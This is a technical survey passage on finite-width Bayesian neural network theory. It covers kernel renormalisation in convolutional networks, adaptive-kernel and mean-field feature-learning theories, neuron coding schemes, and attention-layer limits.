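In a fully connected network with one output, finite width multiplies the kernel by a single number, which leaves the mean prediction at $T=0$ unchanged. Convolutional networks seem to gain more from being finite. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, observed that infinitely wide Bayesian networks performed considerably worse than the best finite networks, and attributed this to the infinite networks' fixed kernel. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, compared finite and infinite-width networks on a large scale, under many training settings. The infinite-width kernels consistently beat finite fully connected networks, but finite convolutional networks often beat their infinite-width kernels.

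Aiudi, Pacelli and colleagues (2023), in *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning*, studied networks with one hidden layer to find the reason. In fully connected networks, the factor $Q$ always multiplies the prior variance $s^2$ of the readout weights, so an infinitely wide network with readout variance $Qs^2$ makes the same predictions as the finite one. A finite network therefore cannot beat an infinitely wide network with the best readout variance. The argument assumes Bayesian sampling, standard scaling and $P$ proportional to $N$.

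### What a convolutional layer computes

A fully connected unit that takes a 28-by-28 image as input has 784 weights, one per pixel. A convolutional layer instead uses small filters, for instance 7 by 7 pixels (locality), and applies each filter at many positions of the image with the same 49 weights (weight sharing). The outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel, and the number of channels $N$ plays the role of the width.

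Suppose the positions do not overlap, so that they cut the image into $p$ patches of $M$ pixels. Write $x^{(i)}$ for patch $i$ of image $x$, and $w_c$ for the filter of channel $c$. Then

$$h_{ci}(x)=\frac1{\sqrt M}\,w_c\cdot x^{(i)},\qquad f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt{Np}}\sum_{c=1}^N\sum_{i=1}^p a_{ci}\,\varphi\big(h_{ci}(x)\big).$$

Each channel has a separate readout weight for each position. Let $K^{ij}(x,x')$ be the similarity between patch $i$ of $x$ and patch $j$ of $x'$, which is $s^2$ times the average of $\varphi(h_{ci}(x))\,\varphi(h_{cj}(x'))$ over random filters. The NNGP kernel is the average over positions,

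$$K(x,x')=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^pK^{ii}(x,x').$$

The kernel compares the top left corner of one image with the top left corner of the other, but not with the bottom right, because readout weights at different positions are independent, so products of activations from different positions average to zero.

### A weight for every pair of patches

The derivation follows the one for fully connected networks, with channels in place of units. The variance of a channel's weighted sum of activations now contains cross terms between positions, because the same filter produced the activations at all of them. Adding up the channels gives the renormalised kernel

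$$\tilde K(x,x')=\frac1p\sum_{i,j=1}^pQ_{ij}\,K^{ij}(x,x'),\qquad Q_{ij}=\frac1{Ns^2}\sum_{c=1}^Na_{ci}\,a_{cj}.$$

The order parameter is a $p\times p$ matrix. Under the prior it is close to the identity, which gives back the NNGP kernel. Its effective action is

$$S(Q)=\frac N2\big(\operatorname{Tr}Q-\log\det Q\big)+\frac12\log\det(\tilde K+TI)+\frac12\,y^\top(\tilde K+TI)^{-1}y .$$

When $N$ is much larger than $P$, one can solve for the minimum at $T=0$ to first order. With $v=K^{-1}y$,

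$$Q_{ij}\approx\delta_{ij}+\frac1{Np}\Big[v^\top K^{ij}v-\operatorname{Tr}\big(K^{-1}K^{ij}\big)\Big].$$

The first term in the bracket is large if patches $i$ and $j$ tend to look alike in images with the same label. The second is the average of the first over labels drawn at random from the infinitely wide network. A pair of positions therefore gains weight when its similarities predict the actual labels better than they would predict these random labels on average.

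The Gaussian equivalence is no more rigorous here than in the fully connected case, and it again requires the number of pixels to grow with $P$. The number of patches must stay fixed so that the action has a fixed number of variables.

### Two patches, one informative

Suppose each image has two patches. The left patch shows one of many patterns, which determines the label, $+1$ or $-1$. Each pattern occurs in two training images. The right patch contains noise that differs from image to image. Suppose also that all patterns and noise patches are orthogonal, the activation function is odd, and each patch has similarity 1 with itself. Different patches then have similarity 0.

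A new image with a familiar pattern has similarity $\tfrac12$ with the two training images that share the pattern, since only one of its two patches matches theirs. The regression formula at $T=0$ gives only $\tfrac23$ of the correct label because the infinitely wide network gives the noise as much weight as the pattern.

With as many training images as channels, minimising the action gives

$$Q\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.16&0\\0&0.54\end{pmatrix}.$$

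The informative patch now counts for about twice as much as the noise. The mean prediction rises to 0.81 of the correct label, and the variance between networks falls from 0.67 to 0.38. A single overall factor would have left the mean at $\tfrac23$.

### What weight sharing adds

A locally connected network has filters of the same small size but learns separate weights for each position. Activations at different positions are then independent, so the cross terms vanish and the order parameter has only $p$ numbers, one for each position.

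| Network | Infinite-width kernel | Renormalised kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | $K$ | $Q\,K$ |
| Locally connected | $\frac1p\sum_iK^{ii}$ | $\frac1p\sum_iQ_i\,K^{ii}$ |
| Convolutional | $\frac1p\sum_iK^{ii}$ | $\frac1p\sum_{ij}Q_{ij}\,K^{ij}$ |

In the formulas of Aiudi and colleagues, a locally connected network can also favour an informative position, but it cannot relate one position to another. In the example above, it would make exactly the same predictions as the convolutional network. The formulas therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that local kernel renormalisation needs both locality and weight sharing.

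Changing the example shows what that costs. Let each pattern appear once on the left and once on the right, in two training images with the same label, and leave the other patch blank. Again with as many images as channels, the minimum is

$$Q\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.09&0.59\\0.59&1.09\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose one more pattern appeared in training only on the left and is now shown on the right. The infinitely wide network predicts 0 because its kernel compares only patches in the same position. A locally connected network of any width also predicts 0. The finite convolutional network predicts $0.59/1.09\approx0.54$ of the correct label, because it has learned from the other patterns that a pattern means much the same thing in either position.

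At infinite width, locality affects the kernel of these networks but weight sharing does not. In *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021) studied regression with fixed kernels modelled on convolutional networks and found that locality is key to how fast the test error falls as examples are added.

### Experiments with one hidden layer

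Aiudi and colleagues could not measure the renormalised kernel directly, so they measured how much training changes the empirical kernel. For fully connected networks, the theory gives an average change of order $1/N$ in each entry, so the variance of these changes across entries should shrink like $1/N^2$. For convolutional networks, they argue that the change does not vanish in the proportional limit, but they do not write out the scaling.

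The experiments used random inputs with 6,400 variables, labelled by the sign of their sum, and filters that cut each input into 16 patches. About a hundred tanh networks of each size were trained with Adam on 200 to 1,600 examples at fixed $P/N$. At $P=N$, the variance for fully connected networks shrank like $N^{-2.15}$, a factor of almost 90 over this range. For convolutional networks it shrank like $N^{-0.2}$, a factor of 1.5. With only 1,600 input variables, the fully connected exponent was about $-1.4$, weaker than predicted, and the convolutional networks showed no significant shrinkage. The clear contrast between the architectures is little evidence about their accuracy, because in deep linear networks the hidden kernel changes without affecting the mean prediction.

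In their other experiment, Aiudi and colleagues measured the test loss of networks with erf units that learned to distinguish cars from planes in 500 grey-scale photographs of 28 by 28 pixels. They sampled the networks with Langevin dynamics for five million steps at $T=0.002$. They gave the readout weights a small prior variance, which makes the variance between networks negligible, so the test loss comes almost entirely from the error of the mean prediction. The filter size ranged from 28, which makes the network fully connected, down to 14, 7 and below.

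The loss of the fully connected network fell steadily with width and reached its infinite-width value when the network had about as many units as there were examples. The convolutional networks did better at finite width than at infinite width, even with only four patches. Their loss was lowest at around 50 filters, one for every ten examples, and then rose towards the infinite-width value. The 2020 comparison had found the same pattern, but here differences in variance cannot explain it. These results support the theory only qualitatively, because Aiudi and colleagues did not compare the measured losses with values calculated from the effective action.

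### Paths through several layers

Baglioni and colleagues extended the calculation to deep convolutional networks with their equivalent Wishart approximation. Each position in a layer receives signals from several positions in the layer below. A path follows these connections from a position in the last layer down to one in the first hidden layer. For example, a 2-by-2 filter that moves one step at a time over a 3-by-3 grid produces a 2-by-2 grid. Each of the four positions in the smaller grid connects to four positions in the larger one, so there are 16 paths to nine positions.

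The renormalised kernel has a weight for every pair of paths:

$$\tilde K(x,x')=\frac1{p_L}\sum_{\pi,\pi'}\mathcal Q_{\pi\pi'}\,\mathcal H_{\pi\pi'}(x,x'),$$

where $p_L$ is the number of positions in the last layer. To calculate $\mathcal H_{\pi\pi'}$, start with the similarity of the two first-layer positions where the paths end. Then, for every later layer, multiply it by a gain, the ratio of the kernel entry after the activation function to the entry before it. Two paths that end at the same position can pass through different places on the way and pick up different gains, so they need separate weights. If $\mathcal Q$ is the identity, only pairs of identical paths contribute and the sum is the infinite-width kernel. With one hidden layer it is the formula of Aiudi and colleagues.

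The formula keeps the gains at their infinite-width values while $\mathcal Q$ changes, which is an approximation in addition to the Wishart one. In a linear network all gains are 1 and the formula is exact.

### Tests on FashionMNIST

Baglioni and colleagues tested the deep theory on FashionMNIST, small grey-scale pictures of clothing, with 500 training examples and $T=0.1$. They sampled three architectures with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and varied the number of channels:

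- three layers of ReLU units, followed by an average over all positions, to tell pullovers from coats
- four layers of erf units for the same task, with a grid that shrinks from 4 by 4 to 2 by 2 to a single position
- three layers of erf units to classify all ten kinds of clothing with cross-entropy loss.

In the two pullover-or-coat networks, reducing the number of channels lowered the training loss but raised the test error. Finite width therefore hurt performance here, whereas it had helped with the cars and planes. One difference is that these networks had an ordinary readout variance, and the variance of their predictions grew as the number of channels fell.

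The mean predictions are a more specific test of the path weights. With 125 channels, the sampled means for individual images differed noticeably from those of the infinitely wide network. The theory reproduced much of the variation from image to image. It also reproduced the growth in variance.

In the ten-class network, training accuracy rose as the number of channels fell, and test accuracy had a shallow maximum at an intermediate number. The theory reproduced both trends and usually predicted the correct direction of the shift in each class score, but it overestimated many of the shifts. It can therefore make sizeable errors on single images even when it predicts overall accuracy well.

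In further runs with ten classes and a fixed architecture, the theory predicted accuracy well for erf and linear units but too low for ReLU units. The error for ReLU units seems to come largely from overestimating the change in variance. The Wishart approximation is exact for linear units, yet their measured variance still changed more than the theory predicted. Baglioni and colleagues attribute this to the saddle-point approximation, which assumes few order parameters compared with the network size and the number of examples. This network had 756 order parameters and 500 examples.

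That problem grows quickly with depth. In a network with five layers of 3-by-3 filters that move one pixel at a time, $9^4=6{,}561$ paths lead to each final position, so $\mathcal Q$ would have at least 6,561 rows. The theory does not yet cover max-pooling, a common operation that keeps only the largest activation in each neighbourhood, and no one has tested it on anything close to the full FashionMNIST training set of 60,000 images. Baglioni and colleagues name as next steps max-pooling and larger sampling runs, which would allow comparison with benchmark accuracies. *Separation of scales and a thermodynamic description of feature learning in some CNNs* (2023) presents a separate theory of convolutional networks in which the kernel of every hidden layer adapts to the data.

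## Kernels that adapt to the task

In the rescaling theories, finite width multiplies a fully connected network's kernel by a single factor, and gives a convolutional network's kernel a separate weight for each pair of patches. Other theories solve for the hidden-layer kernel itself. All $P(P+1)/2$ of its independent entries can change, so training can separate two inputs that a random network represents similarly.

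### How the error reshapes the features

Take a network with one hidden layer, and write $h_j$ for the list of $P$ pre-activations that unit $j$ gives to the training inputs. Before training, each list is Gaussian with covariance $K_0$, the input kernel. For fixed hidden weights the outputs are Gaussian too, with the empirical kernel $K_E=\frac{s^2}{N}\sum_j\varphi(h_j)\varphi(h_j)^\top$ as their covariance. Integrating over the readout weights therefore gives each state of the hidden layer a probability proportional to

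$$\exp\Big[-\tfrac12\sum_jh_j^\top K_0^{-1}h_j-\tfrac12\,y^\top(K_E+TI)^{-1}y-\tfrac12\log\det(K_E+TI)\Big].$$

The units influence one another only through $K_E$. In a wide network $K_E$ is an average over many units, so it should stay close to its mean over trained networks, $\bar K$. Now single out one unit. It contributes $\frac{s^2}N\varphi(h)\varphi(h)^\top$ to the kernel, and to first order in this small contribution its pre-activations have the distribution

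$$p(h)\propto\exp\Big\{-\tfrac12h^\top K_0^{-1}h+\frac{s^2}{2N}\Big[\big(v\cdot\varphi(h)\big)^2-\varphi(h)^\top(\bar K+TI)^{-1}\varphi(h)\Big]\Big\},$$

$$v=(\bar K+TI)^{-1}y=\frac{y-\bar f}{T},\qquad \bar K=s^2\,\big\langle\varphi(h)\varphi(h)^\top\big\rangle_{p}.$$

The list $v$ is the error on the training examples, divided by the temperature. Each equation depends on the result of another. The kernel determines the predictions and so the error, and the error makes units more likely to have activations that line up with it, because such units make the labels easier to fit. A layer of such units has a kernel that is stronger along the error, which lowers the error and so weakens its effect on the units. One can look for a solution that satisfies all the equations by starting from the NNGP kernel and repeating the calculation until nothing changes.

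Under standard scaling with $P$ fixed, the square bracket carries a factor of $1/N$, so the push vanishes as the network widens and the NNGP kernel returns. Mean-field scaling removes this factor. It divides the output covariance by $N$, and the temperature also has to fall to $T/N$. Since $(K_E/N+TI/N)^{-1}=N(K_E+TI)^{-1}$, the fit to the labels becomes $N$ times stronger, while the determinant gains only a constant. At infinite width the distribution becomes

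$$p(h)\propto\exp\Big\{-\tfrac12h^\top K_0^{-1}h+\tfrac{s^2}2\big(v\cdot\varphi(h)\big)^2\Big\}.$$

The width has dropped out, so features change by a finite amount however wide the network is. The equations also become exact, because the effective action for the kernel is now $N$ times a fixed function of $P(P+1)/2$ variables, and the probability concentrates on a single kernel as $N$ grows with $P$ fixed. Every trained network then has the same empirical kernel, and regression with it gives the mean prediction. The empirical and renormalised kernels, which differ in the proportional regime, can therefore be the same matrix in this limit.

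A linear network gives a feeling for the size of the effect. With $\varphi(h)=h$ the distribution stays Gaussian, and the solution is

$$\bar K=K+(1-\kappa)\,\bar f\bar f^\top,\qquad \kappa=v^\top Kv,$$

where $K=s^2K_0$ is the NNGP kernel. Suppose $s^2=1$ and there are 100 orthogonal inputs of length $\sqrt d$ with labels of $\pm1$. At $T=0$ the equations give $\kappa\approx0.905$. Each kernel entry moves by about 0.095, up for inputs with the same label and down for inputs with opposite labels, and the eigenvalue along the labels rises from 1 to 10.5. In a network of 200 units with standard scaling, the same data would move each entry by about 0.005.

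### Features that stretch but stay Gaussian

Inbar Seroussi, Gadi Naveh and Zohar Ringel derived equations of this kind for deep fully connected and convolutional networks in *Separation of scales and a thermodynamic description of feature learning*. Each hidden layer of a deep network has its own covariance, which depends on the layer below and on the error signal from above. With nonlinear units, $p(h)$ is no longer Gaussian, so they replaced it with the closest Gaussian. They argue that this approximation works when many kernel eigenvalues of similar size contribute.

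They track feature learning with the quantity $\kappa$ from above. $\kappa$ grows with the training error and the square of the number of examples, and falls with the number of units or channels. It can therefore be of order 1 while $1/N$ is tiny, and an expansion in $1/N$ then fails because it treats the two as equally small. In fully connected networks with standard scaling, $\kappa$ reaches 1 only at a width of a few units, but in convolutional networks it does so at hundreds of channels, where averaging over channels is still reliable.

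One of their examples has a single convolutional layer with erf units, trained on 1,600 random inputs of 20 patches with 64 variables each. The target is linear and depends on the same hidden direction $w^*$ in every patch. The variance of the trained filters along $w^*$ is $1/(1-\kappa)$ times its infinite-width value, and the variance along other directions is unchanged. Calculating $\kappa$ from the error of the infinitely wide network, as first-order perturbation theory does, gives $633/C$ for $C$ channels. This predicts a 94-fold increase in variance at 640 channels and a negative variance at 320. The self-consistent equations avoid the problem because increasing the variance along $w^*$ lowers the error, which lowers $\kappa$. Their predictions matched sampled networks at both sizes, even where the network's root-mean-square test error was about half that of the infinite-width Gaussian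 process.

In a network with two hidden convolutional layers that learned from a teacher, the filter variance was 0.254 along the teacher's filter and about 0.039 along random directions. The distributions were still very close to Gaussian. In fully connected networks with mean-field scaling, the top eigenvalue of the first layer's weight covariance was two to three times its infinite-width value, and the other eigenvalues did not change. In these networks, training increased the variance along the relevant direction without eliminating it along the others.

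The evidence from photographs is more limited. Seroussi and colleagues trained a five-layer ReLU network with 256 channels on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images and found that its pre-activations were mostly Gaussian, with clear exceptions along the strongest directions of the first two layers. They did not use the equations to predict this network's kernels.

### Error signals and the critical point

Fischer, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks*, describe the same feedback as a selection among kernels. The kernel of a random finite network is itself random, with a variance of order $1/N$. Given the kernel, the outputs are Gaussian, so the prior is a mixture of Gaussian processes. Training raises the probability of the kernels that make the labels likely, and the kernel can adapt more when its prior variance is larger.

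The result is one equation that runs forward through the layers and one that runs backward. At the output, the error signal is the matrix from the square bracket above,

$$A=vv^\top-(\bar K+TI)^{-1}=(\bar K+TI)^{-1}\big(yy^\top-\bar K-TI\big)(\bar K+TI)^{-1},$$

which measures the mismatch between the kernel and the pattern $yy^\top$ of equal and opposite labels. Going back one layer multiplies the entry for two different examples by $s^2\langle\varphi'(h_\mu)\varphi'(h_\nu)\rangle$. On the way forward, each layer's kernel shifts, to first order, by

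$$\frac1{2N}\sum_{\gamma\delta}V_{\mu\nu,\gamma\delta}\,A_{\gamma\delta},$$

where $V$ is the sampling noise that a single random layer adds to the four-point function. The quantity that measures how much random networks differ from one another before training therefore also measures how far training can move their kernels.

The backward factor is closely related to $\chi_\perp$, which equals 1 at the critical initialisation. Kernels adapt most below the critical point, even though a factor of 0.9 per layer would leave only about 14% of the signal after 19 layers. This is because a small weight variance makes the kernel small compared with the labels, which makes the signal at the output larger. Fischer and colleagues tested the balance of these two effects in erf networks with 20 layers of 500 units, where the critical weight variance was about 1.38. Adaptation was strongest well below that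 value and dropped sharply at still smaller variances, where the signal dies out before it reaches the early layers. Shrinking only the output weights strengthened adaptation in every layer.

Fischer and colleagues also measured the alignment between the trained kernel and $yy^\top$ on two tasks: noisy XOR with 100 input variables, and telling the digits 0 and 3 apart. On both tasks, the kernels from the theory and from sampled networks were more aligned with $yy^\top$ than the NNGP kernel was. Rescaling a kernel doesn't change its alignment, so they take the result as evidence against theories that only rescale the kernel.

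The result from Fischer and colleagues is weaker evidence against the rescaling theories than it looks, because they measured a kernel inside the network and those theories describe the renormalised kernel. A deep linear network also develops a label pattern in its hidden kernels, yet a rescaled kernel still gives the network's exact predictions. Most of the tests on the first task also used only 12 examples. When Fischer and colleagues added examples at a fixed width of 500, their theory began to deviate from the sampled networks, because their solution assumes that $\alpha$ is much smaller than 1.

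The general equations seem to be inexact at larger $\alpha$, although Fischer and colleagues call them exact in the proportional regime. In a linear layer the kernel has a Wishart density, which contains the kernel's determinant to the power $(N-P-1)/2$. Their large-deviation formula has the power $N/2$ instead, which is approximately the same only if $P$ is much smaller than $N$.

### Regression with a learned kernel

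Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, solve the mean-field equations without assuming that the pre-activations are Gaussian. A parameter $\gamma_0$ sets the strength of feature learning. It enters as a factor $\gamma_0^2$ on the term $(v\cdot\varphi(h))^2$, so $\gamma_0=0$ recovers the NNGP kernel. For deep networks, they find the kernels by minimising an effective action over one matrix per layer while maximising it over a second, auxiliary matrix per layer. The algorithm starts from the NNGP kernels, estimates the non-Gaussian averages by random sampling, and alternates between updating the two sets of matrices.

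With squared loss, the predictions are those of ordinary regression with the adapted last-layer kernel. Lauditi and colleagues compared these predictions with those of networks of width 5,000 trained on 300 images from two CIFAR-10 classes. The adapted kernel described the results of noisy, Langevin-type training well, while the kernel at initialisation did not. They also derive an adapted NTK for training without noise, which belongs with the theories that follow a kernel over the course of training. The adapted NTK matched the networks only if training included weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. On benchmark data sets, both adapted kernels had a lower test loss than the corresponding fixed ones.

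This seems to conflict with the mean-field test of Baglioni and colleagues, who found that standard and mean-field networks had about the same error in their mean prediction on a similar two-class task. Both findings can be true, since predictions can differ image by image and still have the same average error. The two groups also used different depths and ratios of data to width. Nobody seems to have tested both theories on the same networks, which would be the obvious next step.

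### Similar kernels from different neurons

A kernel leaves out how individual neurons represent the task. Suppose two networks each use a layer of 500 neurons to represent two classes. In the first network, 250 neurons respond to the first class with strength 1, and the other 250 respond to the second class with the same strength. In the second network, one neuron responds to the first class and another to the second, each with strength √250 ≈ 15.8, and the remaining 498 stay silent. The kernels are identical, because in both networks the overlap between two inputs is 250 if they belong to the same class and 0 if they don't.

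van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, worked out which of these arrangements a trained network adopts. They use mean-field scaling and let $N$, $P$ and the input dimension grow together. They also shrink the prior variance of the readout weights as $P$ grows, because the readout weights would otherwise become large enough to undo the scaling. In their main illustration, 500 units learned to sort 500 mutually orthogonal inputs into two random classes. The kernels looked similar for three activation functions, with a block for each class, but the neurons behaved very differently:

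| Activation function | What the neurons do | Name of the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | All respond to every class, with different strengths | Analog |
| Sigmoidal, from 0 to 1 | Large groups share the same response pattern | Redundant |
| ReLU | A few respond strongly and carry the task | Sparse |

The activation function seems to matter so much because it affects the shape of $p(h)$. For linear units, the feedback term is quadratic in $h$, so it stretches a single Gaussian from which every unit is drawn. For nonlinear units, the distribution can have several separate peaks, with the units divided among them. In the sigmoidal case, the readout weights take only a few distinct values, one for each response pattern. For example, a unit with the pattern 1-1-0 responds to the first two of three classes. Sigmoidal units, unlike ReLU units, also have a ceiling on their activation, which may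 be why the task is spread across so many of them.

At low temperature, units cannot easily move from one peak to another, so each unit in a given network keeps its role even though the equations are the same for every unit. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking. A theory that approximates $p(h)$ by one Gaussian cannot describe it, and a theory that tracks only the average kernel can give the right predictions without revealing it.

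In deeper networks the scheme becomes stronger with depth. For two hidden linear layers, the learned part of the kernel is of order 1 in the last layer and of order $1/\sqrt P$ in the first. van Meegen and Sompolinsky trained a linear network with two hidden layers of 100 units on 100 images of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The last layer showed clear blocks for the classes, also on test images. But the network's mean prediction was the same as that of the infinitely wide standard network, and its test error was lower only because the variance between networks was smaller.

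### Rescaled or turned?

The rescaling and adaptive theories seem to give conflicting accounts of the same kind of network. With a single factor $Q$, the mean prediction changes only because $T$ becomes $T/Q$. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* describes this as giving every eigenvector of the kernel a different effective regularisation. The feature directions do not rotate or grow relative to one another. In the adaptive theories, directions can grow separately, and the kernel can acquire new ones.

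The two differ on a target that depends on one hidden direction. Suppose the inputs are 100 independent Gaussian variables and the label is $t+(t^2-1)$, where $t=w^*\cdot x$ for some unit vector $w^*$. A rescaled kernel keeps the rotation symmetry of the NNGP kernel, so it treats all 5,049 quadratic patterns of the same type equally. Regression therefore needs several thousand examples to isolate $t^2-1$, even if a few hundred have already revealed $w^*$ through the linear part $t$. No choice of $Q$ changes this, because a fixed-kernel method cannot use the direction found from the linear part to narrow down the quadratic part.

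A network with adaptive features can make the higher-order parts of a target easier to learn. Once the hidden weights have stretched along $w^*$, so that the kernel is $D$ times stronger in that direction, its eigenvalue for the pattern $t^2$ grows by about $D^2$. With $D = 10$, the quadratic part becomes about a hundred times easier to learn. Ringel and colleagues call this assisted learning, and such targets are known more widely as staircases. With mean-field scaling, finite networks learn the higher-order parts from a number of examples proportional to $d$.

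Ringel and colleagues also identify where the derivation of the factor $Q$ breaks down. The derivation treats the sum $\sum_\mu v_\mu\varphi(w\cdot x_\mu)$ as Gaussian over random hidden weights $w$. This is reasonable while the error still has a linear part, because the sum is then nearly linear in $w$. When the network has almost fully learned the linear part, the remaining error is quadratic, and the sum behaves like $g^2-1$, where $g$ is the standardised component of $w$ along $w^*$. The probability that $g^2-1$ is 8 or more is about 0.3%, but a Gaussian with the same variance gives less than one in a hundred million. The approximation therefore assigns almost no probability to the rare, strongly aligned units from which feature learning starts. It should be most accurate when there is little data per input dimension or when the temperature is high.

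Rubin, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *From Kernels to Features*, bring the two views together with one theory of the output that covers standard scaling, mean-field scaling and everything between. For a linear network they find that the adaptive kernel and a rescaled one give the same mean output. With one hidden layer this takes only a few lines. Use the adapted kernel found above, $\bar K=K+(1-\kappa)\bar f\bar f^\top$, and write $k_*$ for the NNGP kernel values between a new input and the training inputs. The adapted values are then $k_*+(1-\kappa)\bar f(x_*)\bar f$, and the regression formula gives

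$$\bar f(x_*)=\frac{k_*^\top v}{1-\kappa}=Q\,k_*^\top(QK+TI)^{-1}y,\qquad Q=\frac1{1-\kappa}.$$

Only the adapted kernel has become more aligned with the labels, but it makes the same mean predictions as the rescaled kernel at every temperature. The predictions must agree because, in a linear network, one can integrate exactly over the hidden weights first, which leaves one number, or over the readout weights first, which leaves a kernel, and the order of integration cannot affect the result.

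For nonlinear units the cancellation generally fails, and the direction of the change then affects the predictions. An earlier workshop paper by Rubin, Ringel and colleagues, *A Unified Approach to Feature Learning in Bayesian Neural Networks*, derived both theories from one large-deviation calculation and identified cases where kernel scaling misses feature learning that kernel adaptation captures. *From Kernels to Features* adds that the saddle point is sufficient under mean-field scaling, while standard scaling needs further correction terms. These terms are needed when $P$ grows with $N$ because the kernel then has too many entries for the width to determine them all, so the calculation must include their fluctuations. A kernel for 500 examples, for instance, has 125,250 distinct entries, while the width may be only a few hundred.

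The disagreement is partly about which kernel one means and otherwise about the task. A single factor is adequate for linear networks, and apparently for fully connected networks on small sets of digits and photographs. It fails when a network could use one part of the target to find another.

### The price of a full kernel

Solving the adaptive equations takes much more memory and computation as the dataset grows. In the test by Lauditi and colleagues, which used 300 images, each kernel has 45,150 distinct entries, and the algorithm needs two such matrices per layer. For 50,000 photographs, one kernel has 1.25 billion distinct entries, about a hundred times the number of weights in a fully connected network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 units, which has about 12 million on the same data. Doubling the data also makes each matrix inversion take about eight times as much computation.

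Regression with a fixed kernel requires inverting the same large matrix only once. The adaptive equations need a new inverse at every iteration, and for nonlinear units they also need averages over a non-Gaussian distribution in $P$ dimensions. The single-factor theory of Baglioni and colleagues avoids both the repeated inversions and the averages by searching over one number, and it explained 95% or more of the finite-width effect on test loss in their main tests.

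These drawbacks illustrate the tension that Ringel and colleagues see between theories simple enough to solve and theories detailed enough to describe a network closely. They address it by describing only the typical case, just as random matrix theory predicts the distribution of a large random matrix's eigenvalues without diagonalising any particular matrix.

They apply the same idea to kernels by averaging over data sets as well as networks. If the inputs are Gaussian and the target depends on one direction $w^*$, nothing distinguishes the other directions from one another. The covariance of the hidden weights must then have the form

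$$c_\perp I+(c_*-c_\perp)\,w^*w^{*\top},$$

and the loop between error and features closes on two numbers, $c_*$ and $c_\perp$, instead of a $P\times P$ matrix. The reduction relies on the symmetry of the data, which photographs do not have.

### Counting the cost of a feature

Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, give up on exact predictions and ask only how the number of examples needed for learning grows with the size of the problem. Their argument starts from a random network. Suppose that, before training, the probability that its output lines up with the target is $e^{-E}$. Each training example can raise the odds of the aligned networks by only a limited factor, so learning needs at least

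$$P\gtrsim\frac{2T}{k}\,E$$

examples, where $k$ is the typical squared error of a random network and is of order 1. The task is then to estimate $E$. The rare random networks that happen to match the target must have some internal structure, and *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* compares the costs of a few candidate structures by hand. The cheapest one is the prediction for what a trained network will look like.

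Take a network with two hidden layers of $N_1$ and $N_2$ units, standard scaling, and a target that is a cubic polynomial of $t=w^*\cdot x$. If both layers stay random, the cost is about $d^3$. Alternatively, $M$ units in the second layer can specialise, which means that their pre-activations follow $t$. Each specialised unit costs about $d$. The readout must then build the cubic function from $M$ of the $N_2$ units, which costs about $N_2/M$. The total $Md+N_2/M$ is smallest at $M=\sqrt{N_2/d}$, where it is about $\sqrt{N_2d}$. In a third arrangement a few first-layer units follow $t$, and all second-layer units lean slightly towards the cubic target. For $d=100$ and $N_2=10{,}000$, and ignoring constant factors, the costs are:

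| Structure | Cost | $N_1=100$ | $N_1=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers random | $d^3$ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Second-layer units follow $t$ | $\sqrt{N_2d}$ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First-layer units follow $t$, second layer leans | $(N_1N_2d)^{1/3}$ | 464 | 2,154 |

As the first layer widens, the most favourable structure changes, and the specialised units should move from the first layer to the second, at around $N_1=1{,}000$ in this example. Sampled erf networks behaved this way. The number of specialised first-layer units grew like $N_1^{1/3}$ up to a transition, beyond which second-layer units specialised and the first layer went back to looking random. When $N_1$, $N_2$ and $d$ grew together, the learning curves for different sizes coincided when plotted against $P/d$, as expected from the table. In networks with one hidden layer, the number of specialised units scaled as $\sqrt{N/d}$.

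These calculations are short enough to do by hand, yet they predict which features appear and in which layer, which the rescaling theories cannot do. However, they give exponents rather than error values. Someone also has to propose the right candidate structures, and the rules for how a feature passes from one layer to the next are heuristics supported by experiments. Rubin and colleagues have not yet extended the calculations to networks that pack many interacting features into the same units.

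The bound is proportional to the temperature, so it can become uninformative when the temperature is very low or under mean-field scaling, where the network may fit the training set without learning the target. The full kernel equations are exact under mean-field scaling, so the method that needs less computation is least secure in the regime where those equations are most reliable.

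## Attention and transformers

A transformer computes some of its weights afresh from every input. It reads a sequence of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a list of numbers. An attention head multiplies every token by three weight matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and then mixes the values from different positions:

$$G_{ab}=\frac{q_a\cdot k_b}{\sqrt d},\qquad \Omega_{ab}=\frac{e^{G_{ab}}}{\sum_c e^{G_{ac}}},\qquad \text{output}_a=\sum_b\Omega_{ab}\,v_b .$$

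$d$ is the dimension of the queries and keys. The score $G_{ab}$ measures how well the query at position $a$ matches the key at position $b$. The softmax in the second formula turns each query's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. An attention layer has $H$ heads, each with its own weight matrices, and another matrix combines their outputs.

### Why width alone does not give a Gaussian limit

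A fully connected layer has a fixed kernel at infinite width because it averages over many independent units. *Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) showed that widening a single attention head does not have this effect. For a sequence of $n$ tokens, the head's table of scores has $n^2$ entries however long the queries are, and each entry stays random. All the head's outputs use this table, so they remain dependent on one another.

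The simplest case is a sequence of one token and a head without softmax. The attention weight is then a single Gaussian number $g$, and the output is $g$ times a Gaussian value. The output's fourth moment is three times that of a Gaussian with the same variance. With $H$ heads the ratio is $1+2/H$, which is 1.17 for twelve heads and 1.02 for a hundred, so the number of heads has the same effect as the number of units in a linear layer. Hron and colleagues proved that the output converges to a Gaussian process when the number of heads and the query length both go to infinity. Ringel and colleagues remark that practical networks rarely reach limits of this kind.

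In the limit, an attention layer turns the kernel $K_{ij}(x,x')$ between token $i$ of one sequence and token $j$ of another into

$$K'_{ab}(x,x')=\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}(x,x')\;\mathbb E\big[\Omega_{ai}(x)\,\Omega_{bj}(x')\big].$$

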